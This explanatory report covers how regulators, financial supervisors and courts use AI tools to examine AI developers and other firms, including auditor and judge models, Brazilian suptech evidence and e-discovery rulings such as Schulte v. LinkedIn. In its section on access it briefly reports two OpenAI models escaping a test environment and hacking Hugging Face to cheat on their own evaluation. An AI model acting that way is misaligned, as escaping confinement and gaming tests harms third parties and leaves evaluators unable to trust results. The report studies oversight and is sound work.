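# How regulators and courts use AI tools to scrutinize AI systems

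## Why oversight bodies turn to AI tools

Governments have given a growing number of public bodies the task of judging artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These oversight bodies include regulators, such as the European Union's AI Office, which can fine companies, and courts, which may have to decide what an AI system did to someone. They also include public testing institutes, which examine AI models but may have no power to penalise anyone. The companies that build AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called developers.

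A developer knows how it trained a model, what its own tests found and which faults it chose to accept, while an oversight body knows only what the developer discloses and what it can find out independently. This difference in knowledge is the expertise gap. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, Von Knebel writes that the companies being regulated hold almost all the know-how needed to govern advanced AI. But *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a study of schemes in which companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision, notes that firms expert at building a system may lack the skill or resources to assess it beyond basic performance figures.

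Several oversight bodies now use AI tools to narrow the gap. Whether the tools can do so depends on what the gap consists of.

### Staff, time and access

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aircraft certification and the approval of medical software, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They say an auditor needs competence (expert staff), capacity (enough staff and money) and access (to information). Most oversight bodies are short of people who understand the systems, time to read the material, and access to the systems themselves.

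Regulators struggle to recruit specialists, largely because private companies pay more, as von Knebel points out. In the EU, national authorities and the AI Office in Brussels share enforcement of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. Depending on the country, the national authorities have "limited to no technical expertise" in assessing AI, according to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*.

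The EU's AI Office has few staff to scrutinize AI systems. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. A few days later McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported for the Associated Press that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In October Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times figure of about 40 in the Office's AI safety unit. These numbers probably describe much the same team. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US may need hundreds of employees, though they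 call their estimate a rough first attempt.

A serious investigation can require more reading than people expect. When the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, it received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. At two minutes a page, that is 20,000 hours of reading, or about three months of full-time reading for 40 people.

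Access depends mostly on the law. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These powers have gaps. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. The EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the breach fell into what Uuk, summarising the New York Times,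 calls a murky area for enforcement.

AI tools can greatly ease the shortage of time. At one second a page, software would finish those 600,000 pages in a week. AI tools cannot provide access to documents that a developer never hands over, but once an oversight body has lawful access to a model, software can run far more tests on it than staff could by hand. The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. A language model can explain a technical filing to a lawyer in plain words, but the lawyer still needs a way to tell whether the explanation is right.

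### What the tools do

The oldest and simplest use of AI tools is sorting documents. An official gives the software a set of files and a question, and the software marks the files relevant to the question. Two measures of its performance are recall, the share of relevant files that it marks, and precision, the share of marked files that are relevant. Suppose a developer hands over 10,000 emails, of which 100 discuss a known safety fault, and the software marks 120 emails, 90 of them correctly. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent, and its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75 percent.

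An oversight body's staff notice poor precision because they waste hours opening irrelevant emails. Poor recall can go unnoticed, since nobody opens the relevant emails that the software missed. To estimate recall, someone has to read a sample of what the software set aside.

Other tools search a developer's documentation for passages that address each legal requirement and report what is present, missing or lacking in detail. What these tools can check depends on the law as much as on the software. The AI Act, for example, obliges providers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them a "good understanding" of what a model can and cannot do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, observes that this duty is underspecified, so a provider might report good performance across many tasks and add only general caveats. Software can confirm that the caveats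 are there, but somebody still has to decide whether they are good enough.

A third use is reading test records. Developers and testing institutes keep a transcript of each test, a full record of what the model wrote and did. These transcripts can be long, and a tester may produce thousands of them. A judge model, which is an AI model that scores or classifies what another model or a document says, might go through a transcript and mark every point where the tested model gave its user false information. Sampling a few lines by hand is a poor substitute when the tested model is an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that safeguards built around a single harmful request work much less well when the harm emerges over a long sequence of actions, each innocent by itself. A human reader who sees only an extract faces the same difficulty.

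Finally, a tool can question a model directly. The model being examined, such as a chatbot that a developer is about to release, is called the target model. A second AI model, the auditor model, writes the questions and simulates the target's surroundings. It might play a company's finance director and ask the target model to help hide a loss from shareholders. A judge model then scores the transcript. Recall and precision apply here as well. If the target model agreed to the fraud in 50 conversations and the judge model flagged 40 of them, the judge's recall is 80 percent.

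Officials have to trust AI tools more for some jobs than for others. An official can check whether an email was sorted correctly by reading it, but checking a judge model's verdict on a long transcript takes hours. When an auditor model finds nothing wrong, that may be because the target model is sound or because the auditor's questions missed the problem.

### Independent checking or a new dependence

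Supporters of AI tools start from the weakness of oversight that relies on documents. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) argues that a regulator that audits a system directly does not have to trust the developer's claims about it. Audits range from a review of documents to a full inspection of how a system works and what it produces. Full inspections are far more likely to uncover flaws, but they require data scientists and secure computing facilities. A small public body is therefore likely to review only what the developer chose to write. If AI analysis makes deeper inspection cheaper, the body can check claims it once had to take on trust.

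In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that supervision after the fact no longer manages risk once AI systems make and carry out decisions without human approval. They say regulators would need to watch much more closely, which is practical only with automation. They also cite the Mills Review, a 2026 study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns that a regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for the outcome of a decision that a firm has delegated to AI. They disclose that Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded their research. Its commercial interest is a reason for caution, but not for dismissing the argument.

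The worry is that an oversight body will overcome its ignorance of a product only by relying on the company that makes it. Von Knebel calls it "information capture" when a regulator comes to base its decisions on what the regulated company supplies. A company can bring this about by burying the regulator in complex material or by handing over only a favourable selection. A document-sorting tool works well against the first tactic but does not help with the second. It may even make selective disclosure more harmful, since a thorough machine analysis of a one-sided file looks more convincing than a hurried human one.

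Von Knebel also warns that borrowing expertise without building any inside the regulator can deepen dependence over time. The warning is about older arrangements, such as staff exchanges with industry and advisory panels, but it applies to AI tools too, because the most capable models come from a handful of developers that regulators are also examining. An agency that uses a developer's model to read that developer's filings can work faster, but it becomes more independent only if its staff would notice when the model got something wrong.

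### An older case: Boeing and the FAA

Regulators relied on industry expertise long before AI. Since 1958, US law has let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe, delegate part of that work to private experts, including the manufacturers' own employees. The rationale was that engineers who work on an aircraft every day know it better than officials do, and that the FAA could not hire enough people to keep up. For each project, the agency chose which parts to review itself and which to delegate. In early 2020, close to 1,400 Boeing employees held delegated roles, slightly more than the total of about 1,340 people in the FAA's aircraft certification service.

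The FAA certified the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. False readings triggered the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

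In a February 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the process itself failed. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the delegation arrangement did not ensure that the Boeing employees acting for the agency were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

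The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described this dependence in more detail. Its report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, is harsher in tone but rests on internal records. Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn closer FAA scrutiny, so the agency was deciding what to examine partly on the basis of the manufacturer's own view of what mattered. In 2016 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data but did not pass them on to the agency. Both problems became core factors in the two crashes. A further committee document (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of employees in that role reported "undue pressure" from management. It also quotes a 2015 email in which a Boeing employee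 said FAA officials at a presentation on the aircraft were "like dogs watching T.V."

Von Knebel calls the case an example of regulatory capture and writes that Boeing was essentially regulating itself. That goes somewhat beyond the inspector general's findings, since the FAA kept part of the certification work. Stein and colleagues class aviation among the regimes in which public bodies are heavily involved at every step, from designing an audit to judging the evidence. The FAA had the legal powers and the formal role but did not understand the system that mattered most.

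The comparison with AI tools holds only in part, because an oversight body can measure how often a tool misses a fault. It can plant known faults in a set of documents or transcripts and count how many the tool finds. The FAA had no easy way to measure how often Boeing's engineers would keep a concern to themselves. To run this test, though, an oversight body needs staff who can write realistic faults, and it has trouble hiring them.

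## Supervisory technology in finance

For decades, financial authorities have used software called supervisory technology, or suptech, to monitor companies that know their own business better than officials do. Unlike the newer tools for examining AI developers, suptech has been in use long enough for researchers to measure whether it changes how firms behave.

### From a bank's figures to a supervisor's email

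The Central Bank of Brazil has run a suptech system since the end of 2010. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) describes how it works. Banks and other lenders must by law send the central bank their balance sheets every month or quarter. Software checks that the figures are consistent. It then compares each institution with its own past and with similar institutions, and looks for contradictions within its reports.

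The central bank keeps the exact triggers confidential, but Degryse and colleagues give hypothetical examples. A bank's capital buffer, its cushion against losses, might shrink for several months while staying above the legal minimum. Its profits might fall while those of similar banks in the region hold steady. Or the deposits its branches report might not add up to the total the parent bank reports.

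Any of these can set off an alert. Analysts in a monitoring unit write up the concern and pass it to the department that supervises the institution. Supervisors there collect more information and choose a response, which can range from an exchange of emails to an on-site visit. The institution then corrects the problem or explains its figures. The median case takes 25 days to resolve, and the average is about 50 because some cases take much longer.

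Officials use the software only to decide where to look. An alert does not mean that a bank has broken a rule, and it carries no penalty.

### From ratios to language models

The first suptech tools, in the 1990s, calculated financial ratios so that supervisors in advanced economies could monitor banks between inspections. A similar but larger-scale tool at the US Federal Reserve statistically analyzes hundreds of variables from banks' financial statements, such as overdue loans, to find the banks most likely to run into trouble.

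Machine learning then helped supervisors sort documents as well as numbers. France's financial supervisor, the ACPR, built Veridic, a tool that reads the information sheets insurers must publish about life insurance products. It extracts each product's features and ranks the products by complexity, so that staff can start with the ones customers are most likely to misunderstand. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, who describe Veridic in a report for the ratings group S&P Global, also cite an Italian tool that checks bond documents for misleading environmental claims and cut the time for an analysis from four hours to ten minutes. They do not say how many misleading claims the tool misses. If it misses many, the Italian regulator would be worse informed than if an official had done the analysis by hand.

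Language models are the newest stage of supervisory technology. Prenio, of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, says supervisors have always wanted help with huge volumes of narrative reports. He expects generative AI to improve older text-analysis tools and make them easier for ordinary staff to use.

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, is developing an AI tool to help staff with the reading they do before inspecting a firm. *The Global State of SupTech* (Amstad, 2026), a speech by FINMA's chair, describes how it works. One model, trained on patterns from a large number of past inspections, picks out passages that deserve a closer look. A second model checks each suggestion against the text to catch anything the first model made up. Only suggestions that pass this check reach a supervisor, who makes every decision. The tool runs on FINMA's own computers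 and was still a proof of concept in June 2026.

The second model can improve precision by discarding false alarms, but it doesn't improve recall because it receives only the passages that the first model flagged.

### What happened when Brazil's software raised an alert

The best evidence that suptech changes how firms behave comes from the Brazilian system. Degryse and colleagues studied "SupTech events", the supervisory actions that follow from the software's alerts. Their sample covers 1,285 institutions that lend to businesses. Between 2010 and 2022, 204 of them had at least one event, and 30 of those had more than one. About 60 percent of the events concerned rule breaches, and the rest concerned inconsistencies in financial reports.

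The researchers compared how affected banks changed after an event with how other banks changed over the same period, a method known as difference-in-differences. If problem loans rose from 5 to 6 percent of assets at affected banks and stayed at 5 percent elsewhere, the method would attribute the extra percentage point to the event. Their basic equation is:

$$y_{b,t} = \beta\,\text{PostSupTech}_{b,t} + \delta X_{b,t-1} + \alpha_b + \alpha_t + \varepsilon_{b,t}$$

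Here $y_{b,t}$ is an outcome for bank $b$ in month $t$, such as problem loans as a share of assets. $\text{PostSupTech}$ equals 1 for the 24 months after the bank's first event and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures the effect. $X$ holds the bank's size, capital and other traits from the month before. The term $\alpha_b$ removes lasting differences between banks, $\alpha_t$ removes anything that hit all banks in the same month, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder.

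After an event, the problem loans that banks reported rose by about 20 percent, and so did the money they set aside for expected losses. Both increases appeared almost at once and faded after 15 to 18 months. Capital and total lending did not change significantly, though profits fell slightly in some tests. Degryse and colleagues conclude that the banks were disclosing risks they had previously left out of their reports.

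Banks also became more careful about whom they lent to. Many firms borrow from several banks, so the researchers could compare how an affected and an unaffected bank treated the same firm in the same quarter. Affected banks cut credit by 3 to 5 percent for firms that were behind on their payments, relative to healthier borrowers. They also charged these firms interest rates about 10 percent higher and shortened their loans by about 15 percent.

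The weaker firms could not fully replace the lost credit elsewhere, and their employment and revenue fell by about 1 percent. These effects are small compared with those of on-site inspections. Banks cut credit to unproductive borrowers by 20 percent after the inspections that Bonfim and colleagues studied, and by 60 percent after those that Passalacqua and colleagues studied.

Degryse and colleagues attribute banks' change in lending after an email to moral suasion, in which contact with a supervisor teaches a bank what the supervisor worries about and how much it can find out. The events did not force banks to raise capital, and the central bank did not publicize them, so neither new capital rules nor embarrassment in front of investors explains the change well. Few of the events concerned loans, and the results hold when those few are excluded.

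Several patterns fit this explanation. The effect came mainly from events about rule breaches, from which a bank can learn more about the supervisor's views than from a query about mismatched figures. It was stronger among banks in cities where the central bank has no office, perhaps because they had assumed nobody was watching closely. Other banks in the same municipality also reacted, although they had received no query. Their reported problem loans rose by 12 percent and their provisions for losses by 10 percent.

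The evidence against the alternatives is stronger than the evidence for persuasion. A bank that hears about a breach may learn what the supervisor wants, or it may fear a fine next time. The study's definition of moral suasion is broad enough to cover both. The difference matters for public institutes that test AI models, because many of these institutes cannot impose fines.

Degryse and colleagues also tested whether the events caused the change. The software is supposed to find banks that are heading for trouble, so their loans might have gone bad anyway, and affected banks were larger, less profitable and more thinly capitalised than the others. Affected and unaffected banks followed similar paths before the events. Matching each affected bank with a similar unaffected one gave similar results, and randomly chosen false dates produced no effect. The most convincing evidence is that affected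 banks moved their credit ratings for their riskiest borrowers closer to the ratings that other banks gave the same firms. Bad luck would not explain this shift, which looks like a correction of ratings that had been too generous.

The study cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the people who used it. It compares banks that supervisors contacted after an alert with banks they did not contact, so it does not show how well the same supervisors would have done with a simpler tool. It also does not report the alerts' recall. The effect came mainly from events handled by more experienced supervisory teams. If that holds for AI oversight, a tool that identifies the right problem will achieve little unless the official who follows up can argue the point with the company.

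### When the software poses as a customer

Brazil's system analyses what firms submit, while the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, has tried testing firms' websites directly. It looks for "sludge", or design that makes things needlessly hard for customers, such as making an unwanted subscription difficult to cancel. In a traditional sludge audit, staff click through a firm's website as a customer would, but in a short pilot the FCA used language models instead.

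The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2026), made up of the FCA and three other UK regulators, published the lessons in June. The models could play different kinds of consumer and perform many audits quickly. But staff had to refine the wording of the instructions to get consistent results, the models sometimes misinterpreted web pages, and people still had to check the findings.

DRCF gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how serious these faults were, but they make this kind of test hard to interpret. If a model cannot find the cancel button, the firm may have hidden it, or the model may have misread the page. If the results change with the wording of the instructions, a difference between two firms' scores may not reflect any difference between their websites.

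The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), another member of the forum, has taken a similar idea further by building an AI agent that goes through online purchases at scale and looks for possible breaches of consumer law. One example is drip pricing, in which a shop advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees during checkout. The DRCF credits this investment with helping the CMA to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 more. Drip pricing is probably easier to check for than sludge, because an official can confirm it by comparing the first price with the last.

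Several of the forum's members now test their AI tools before they use them widely. They write questions, choose the source documents and agree on reference answers, then pass or fail the model according to how well its answers match. The members found that this material takes a lot of time to write, and that the method works best when the requirements are easy to put into words, which is rarely true of a judgement about whether a company has been careful enough.

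### How many authorities use AI

Published figures for AI use among financial authorities range from 2 percent, in a 2025 survey by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions (cited by Fernández and colleagues), to about three quarters, in Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a figure between the two. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published another survey in June 2026.

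Most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each survey asked.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Banking | 35 institutions, 2026 | Any use of AI in supervision | 74% use some |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 130 authorities, October 2025 to January 2026 | How far the authority has got with AI of any kind | 52% at least piloting, about 20% beyond pilots |
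| Cambridge SupTech Lab | 148 authorities, 2025 | Generative AI only | 34% at least piloting, 2% in sustained deployment |
| IOSCO | 49 authorities, early 2025 | Suptech in general, with or without AI | Mostly mid-level technology |

Central Banking counts an authority as an AI user even if its staff only use it to summarise documents, which is the most common use. Far fewer authorities use AI for any specific supervisory task. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 31 percent of authorities were piloting or using AI to detect market misconduct, the most common task on its list, and 24 percent were doing so in their inspection processes. No more than 10 percent had fully deployed AI for any one task.

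The growth in AI use is less certain than its current level. Central Banking's figure roughly tripled in a year, from 24 percent in 2025, but the samples are small, and a change from about 8 of 33 institutions to 26 of 35 could partly reflect who replied. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* found that 64 percent of institutions used suptech in 2025. A larger share now reports using AI than reported using any suptech a year earlier, which suggests that many are counting general office assistants. Some growth is real, though. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) cites SupTech Lab figures for emerging and developing economies, where the share of authorities piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis rose from 17 to 30 percent between 2024 and 2025.

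IOSCO published its figures in June 2026, but they are the oldest because the survey dates from early 2025. The 49 authorities that responded oversee more than 75 percent of the world's securities markets by value, according to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026). About 92 percent named efficiency as a reason for adopting suptech, and 86 percent rated cyber and data security as a high or critical risk. IOSCO also found that funding gaps were slowing plans for machine learning. Amstad, who chairs the IOSCO forum behind the survey, says most uses of suptech are only partly in place.

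Old computer systems hold many authorities back. *High expectation but low integration*, a 2026 BIS paper, found that almost half of the authorities it surveyed still had fragmented supervision systems, which makes it hard to combine their information about a single firm. Experience matters too. In developing economies, the authorities with the most advanced AI tools had generally been experimenting for six to eight years, according to World Bank staff writing in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's report.

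### From banks to AI developers

Some of this experience should carry over to AI oversight. The Brazilian system looks for contradictions between a bank's own figures, and an oversight body could do the same with a developer's documents. If a developer's public safety report and confidential filing give different results for the same test, software can flag the mismatch without knowing how the model works. The spillover to neighbouring banks is also encouraging because AI developers watch each other closely, so a pointed question to one might make the others more careful, though nobody has yet measured this.

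AI developers will be much harder to compare than banks. Brazil's central bank keeps a register of nearly all business loans above a small threshold, and a 1999 rule makes banks grade every loan on the same nine-level scale. A supervisor can therefore see when one bank rates a borrower as safe and another rates the same borrower as risky. AI developers have no common scale. Each chooses many of its own safety tests, and EU law leaves them much freedom in how they describe a model. Herrera, Chitman and Zárate Moreno of the Inter-American Development Bank argue in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's report that an authority needs a legal mandate to request detailed risk data before AI can help it much. Good reporting rules may at first matter more for AI oversight than good software.

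AI oversight bodies also have fewer cases to learn from than financial supervisors do. Brazil's software can compare a bank with similar banks because the country has more than a thousand lenders, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. FINMA's tool was trained on many past inspections, but the EU's AI Office has no comparable archive because it has only just begun to question developers formally.

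A bank does not help make its supervisor's tools and cannot influence what they flag. Financial authorities now often build on outside AI models, and 48 percent of those surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance use OpenAI's. For a bank supervisor, the main risk is relying on one supplier, but an AI regulator may have to examine that supplier.

Financial authorities are only beginning to supervise AI. In the SupTech Lab's survey, 54 percent of authorities said they lacked the capability to assess AI-based tools and models. In May 2026 IOSCO published a toolkit to guide human examiners at securities regulators in reviewing how firms use AI. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) describes it as a common basis for discussions between authorities and firms, meant to complement national rules. According to Mondo Visione, a financial markets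 news service, the toolkit covers governance, outsourcing, disclosure and record-keeping, and includes indicators for tracking how much AI firms use.

Few authorities collect the data that such supervision would require. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 24 percent gather information on how widely firms use AI, and 43 percent have no plans to start within two years. Half of the regulators rank biased algorithms among the top five risks of AI in finance, but only 5 percent collect any data on them.

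## AI document review in litigation

When someone sues a company, the company searches its own emails, chat messages and spreadsheets for the evidence that person needs. These records have no common format, unlike the figures a bank supervisor can order every lender to report in the same way. Lawyers have used machine learning for this search since about 2005 and have spent much of that time arguing over how to tell whether it works.

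In a US civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. The producing party searches its own files for documents to give the requesting party. Federal rules limit discovery to relevant material that is worth the cost of finding, and they exclude privileged material, such as a lawyer's confidential advice. In a suit against an AI developer, discovery could include safety test results, engineers' messages and logs of chatbot conversations.

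Lawsuits can involve enormous numbers of documents. Netflix handed over almost 15 million pages in one antitrust case, according to Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues in Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). In a Kansas case, handling about 320,000 documents cost roughly $790,000, or about $2.50 each. Most of the money goes to paying people to read. In a 2012 survey by the research institute RAND, reading and sorting accounted for 73 percent of the total cost.

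### From trained classifiers to written instructions

In the 2010s companies began to sell technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software helps decide which documents are relevant. Suppose parents sue a developer, claiming it knew that its chatbot gave teenagers dangerous diet advice. The developer's lawyers read a few thousand documents and mark each one relevant or irrelevant. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, learns which patterns of words go with each mark and predicts the marks for the rest.

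The earliest version, TAR 1, finishes training the classifier before using it. Lawyers also mark a control set, which the classifier never trains on, and compare the classifier's predictions for that set with their own marks. They add training documents until the predictions stop improving. The software then scores the whole collection, and people read only the documents that score above a cutoff. In TAR 2, the software learns from each decision lawyers make throughout the review and keeps moving the unread documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue.

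Generative review replaces the marked examples with written instructions. Lawyers describe the case, the people involved and what counts as relevant, and a language model applies the description to each document. The best-known tool is aiR for Review, from the software company Relativity. It scores documents from 4 (highly relevant) down to 0 (junk), with 2 for borderline documents and −1 for those it could not process. It also quotes the passages it relied on and gives its reasons. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) write in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that the tool also argues against its own conclusion by listing assumptions or missing facts that could reverse it.

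Lawyers can read these reasons, whereas a classifier gives only a score. But a convincing reason for one document does not show how many relevant documents the tool missed.

### What 92 percent recall leaves out

Lawyers estimate recall by sampling the documents that a tool set aside. The share of relevant documents in that pile is the elusion rate.

Suppose the developer in the diet-advice case has 100,000 documents and its tool marks 12,000 as relevant. Lawyers check a sample of the 12,000 and find that 85 percent really are relevant, so the tool has found about 10,200 relevant documents. They also check a sample of the other 88,000 and find that 1 percent are relevant, so the tool has missed about 880. Recall is therefore:

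$$\text{recall} = \frac{12{,}000 \times 0.85}{12{,}000 \times 0.85 + 88{,}000 \times 0.01} = \frac{10{,}200}{11{,}080} \approx 92\%$$

Recall can be low even when the elusion rate is 1 percent. If the tool had found only 900 relevant documents and set aside 99,000, the same rate would mean 990 missed documents and a recall of 48 percent. Ahmadia and colleagues similarly warn that an elusion rate of 3 percent can go with a recall of 55, 75 or 95 percent, depending on how common relevant documents are and how many documents the tool sets aside.

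Sample size matters too. If lawyers read 1,500 of the 88,000 documents and find 15 relevant ones, the true elusion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. That means about 440 to 1,320 missed documents, and recall of about 88 to 96 percent. Even if a sample of 3,000 contains no relevant documents, by the usual rule of thumb the elusion rate could still be up to 0.1 percent, or 88 missed documents.

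Recall also gives every document the same weight. Most of the 10,200 documents the tool found may be routine, such as meeting invitations and copies of the same report, while one of the 880 it missed may be the message that proves the developer knew. If that message were no harder to spot than the rest, the tool would have an 8 percent chance of missing it. The sample of 1,500 would have less than a 2 percent chance of including it.

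The decisive message may well be harder to spot than the rest. For example, an engineer might write "let's leave the March numbers out of the deck" without mentioning teenagers or diets. A language model might identify this message as relevant if it also had the slides. But the version of aiR that the law firm Redgrave tested in 2026 processed each document separately and could not connect an email with its attachment. Important facts often turn up in several places, though, so a tool that misses one message may find the reply.

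### From *Da Silva Moore* to *Schulte*

US courts accepted review software before most lawyers were comfortable with it. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck became the first judge to approve technology-assisted review (TAR) in a written opinion. He looked at studies comparing TAR with manual review and concluded that it "appears to be better than the available alternatives" and that lawyers should use it in appropriate cases. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he called it "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use TAR, and he warned against holding it to a higher standard than keyword searches or human readers.

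Generative review had no such approval at the start of 2026, and Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* predicted that caution would prevail that year. *Schulte v. LinkedIn* followed within months. Peck (2026), now retired from the bench, describes it as the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance.

The plaintiffs in *Schulte* subscribe to LinkedIn's paid service and accuse the company of monopolising its market. On 15 May 2026 LinkedIn gave them 25 keyword search strings for narrowing down its files. It also disclosed that Relativity aiR would then review the 204,444 documents that matched. The plaintiffs asked for more detail. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn replied that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions and that people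 would check samples from each category.

The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering documents with search strings before the AI review, because the strings might remove relevant ones. They also wanted aiR to review the complete files of all 19 employees whose documents were at issue. Finally, they requested performance figures, including the elusion rate, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool's work.

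Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three in an order signed on 30 June 2026. The plaintiffs had not shown that any of the search strings was too narrow, and reviewing everything would have meant processing several terabytes of data. But she ordered the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days.

Beeler refused to order performance figures because of an agreement about electronic documents that already governed the case. It required each side to disclose whether it would use technology-assisted review (TAR) to filter out irrelevant documents. Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had met its obligation by naming the tool. The plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched for documents. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) quotes the test that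 Beeler applied to such requests, which requires a "specific deficiency" in what the other side handed over, rather than "mere speculation". The number of documents under review was not enough to meet that test.

The order binds no other court, and Beeler did not have to rule on whether letting aiR make the final decisions was acceptable, because the plaintiffs never objected to it. The order is therefore narrower than the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) suggested in calling it a resounding win for the defence.

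The ruling also leaves the requesting party with a circular problem. As ComplexDiscovery points out, only the producing party has the data to measure elusion. The requesting party must identify a gap before it can see the elusion figures, which are the most direct evidence of one.

Even an elusion rate for aiR would not have covered the documents that the search strings removed. If the strings kept 80 percent of the relevant documents and aiR found 92 percent of those, overall recall would be about 74 percent. When a review combines several methods, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single random sample from the whole collection, which would reveal losses at every stage.

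Other requesting parties have obtained more. On 2 July 2026, in *FTC v. Uber*, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, had objected to the scope of what Uber was producing. That case involved conventional TAR, but a similar order could let a regulator see how a company had interpreted a request. In an earlier lawsuit by passengers, Uber had agreed to disclose its recall, and the two sides disputed only the underlying counts. Berman and colleagues note that courts have long disagreed about how much a producing party must reveal about TAR. Courts have not yet settled whether it must disclose the instructions it writes for a language model, which lawyers usually regard as protected work.

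UK courts have been more cautious. In *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal found AI review acceptable as a supplement to human review under rigorous checks, but neither required nor prohibited its use. The tribunal also questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

### How well generative review performs

Two 2026 studies, both led by Robert Keeling of Redgrave, measured aiR against human judgement. The first used a closed case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. An early version, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reported 89 percent recall and 85 percent precision. The final article, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, reports 83.9 percent recall and 84.7 percent precision.

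Redgrave's lawyers wrote instructions based on the guidance human reviewers had received in the original case. They tried the instructions on 50 documents, found that the tool gave too much weight to certain industry terms, and revised the wording. After a second batch of 50 and another revision, they ran the tool on a sample of 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments. Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the 1,600 between them and decided which were relevant. The researchers told them not to defer to the tool's answers, but the article does not say whether the two lawyers could see those answers.

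The two lawyers found 559 relevant documents. The tool had marked 469 of them relevant and 69 borderline, and had failed to process another nine. It had rejected only 12, marking ten as irrelevant and two as junk. If lawyers treated every borderline document as relevant, recall would rise to 96.2 percent, but precision would fall to 58.4 percent. The tool's recall therefore depends more on how people handle borderline documents than on its outright mistakes.

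About 35 percent of the documents in the sample were relevant, an unusually high share that helps precision. If only 7 percent had been relevant and the tool had made errors at the same rates, its precision would have been about 45 percent. The researchers also excluded the roughly 6 percent of files that contained too little or too much text. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

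The tool did worse at assigning documents to particular issues in the case. One issue concerned only the year 2023, but the tool had no access to document dates, and only 18 percent of the documents it assigned to that issue belonged there. The researchers also tried the tool on the company's workpapers, which included templates and checklists, but gave up after a small sample. The extracted text did not show which boxes had been ticked. Similar problems could affect cases against AI developers, whose test results may well be in spreadsheets, charts and linked files.

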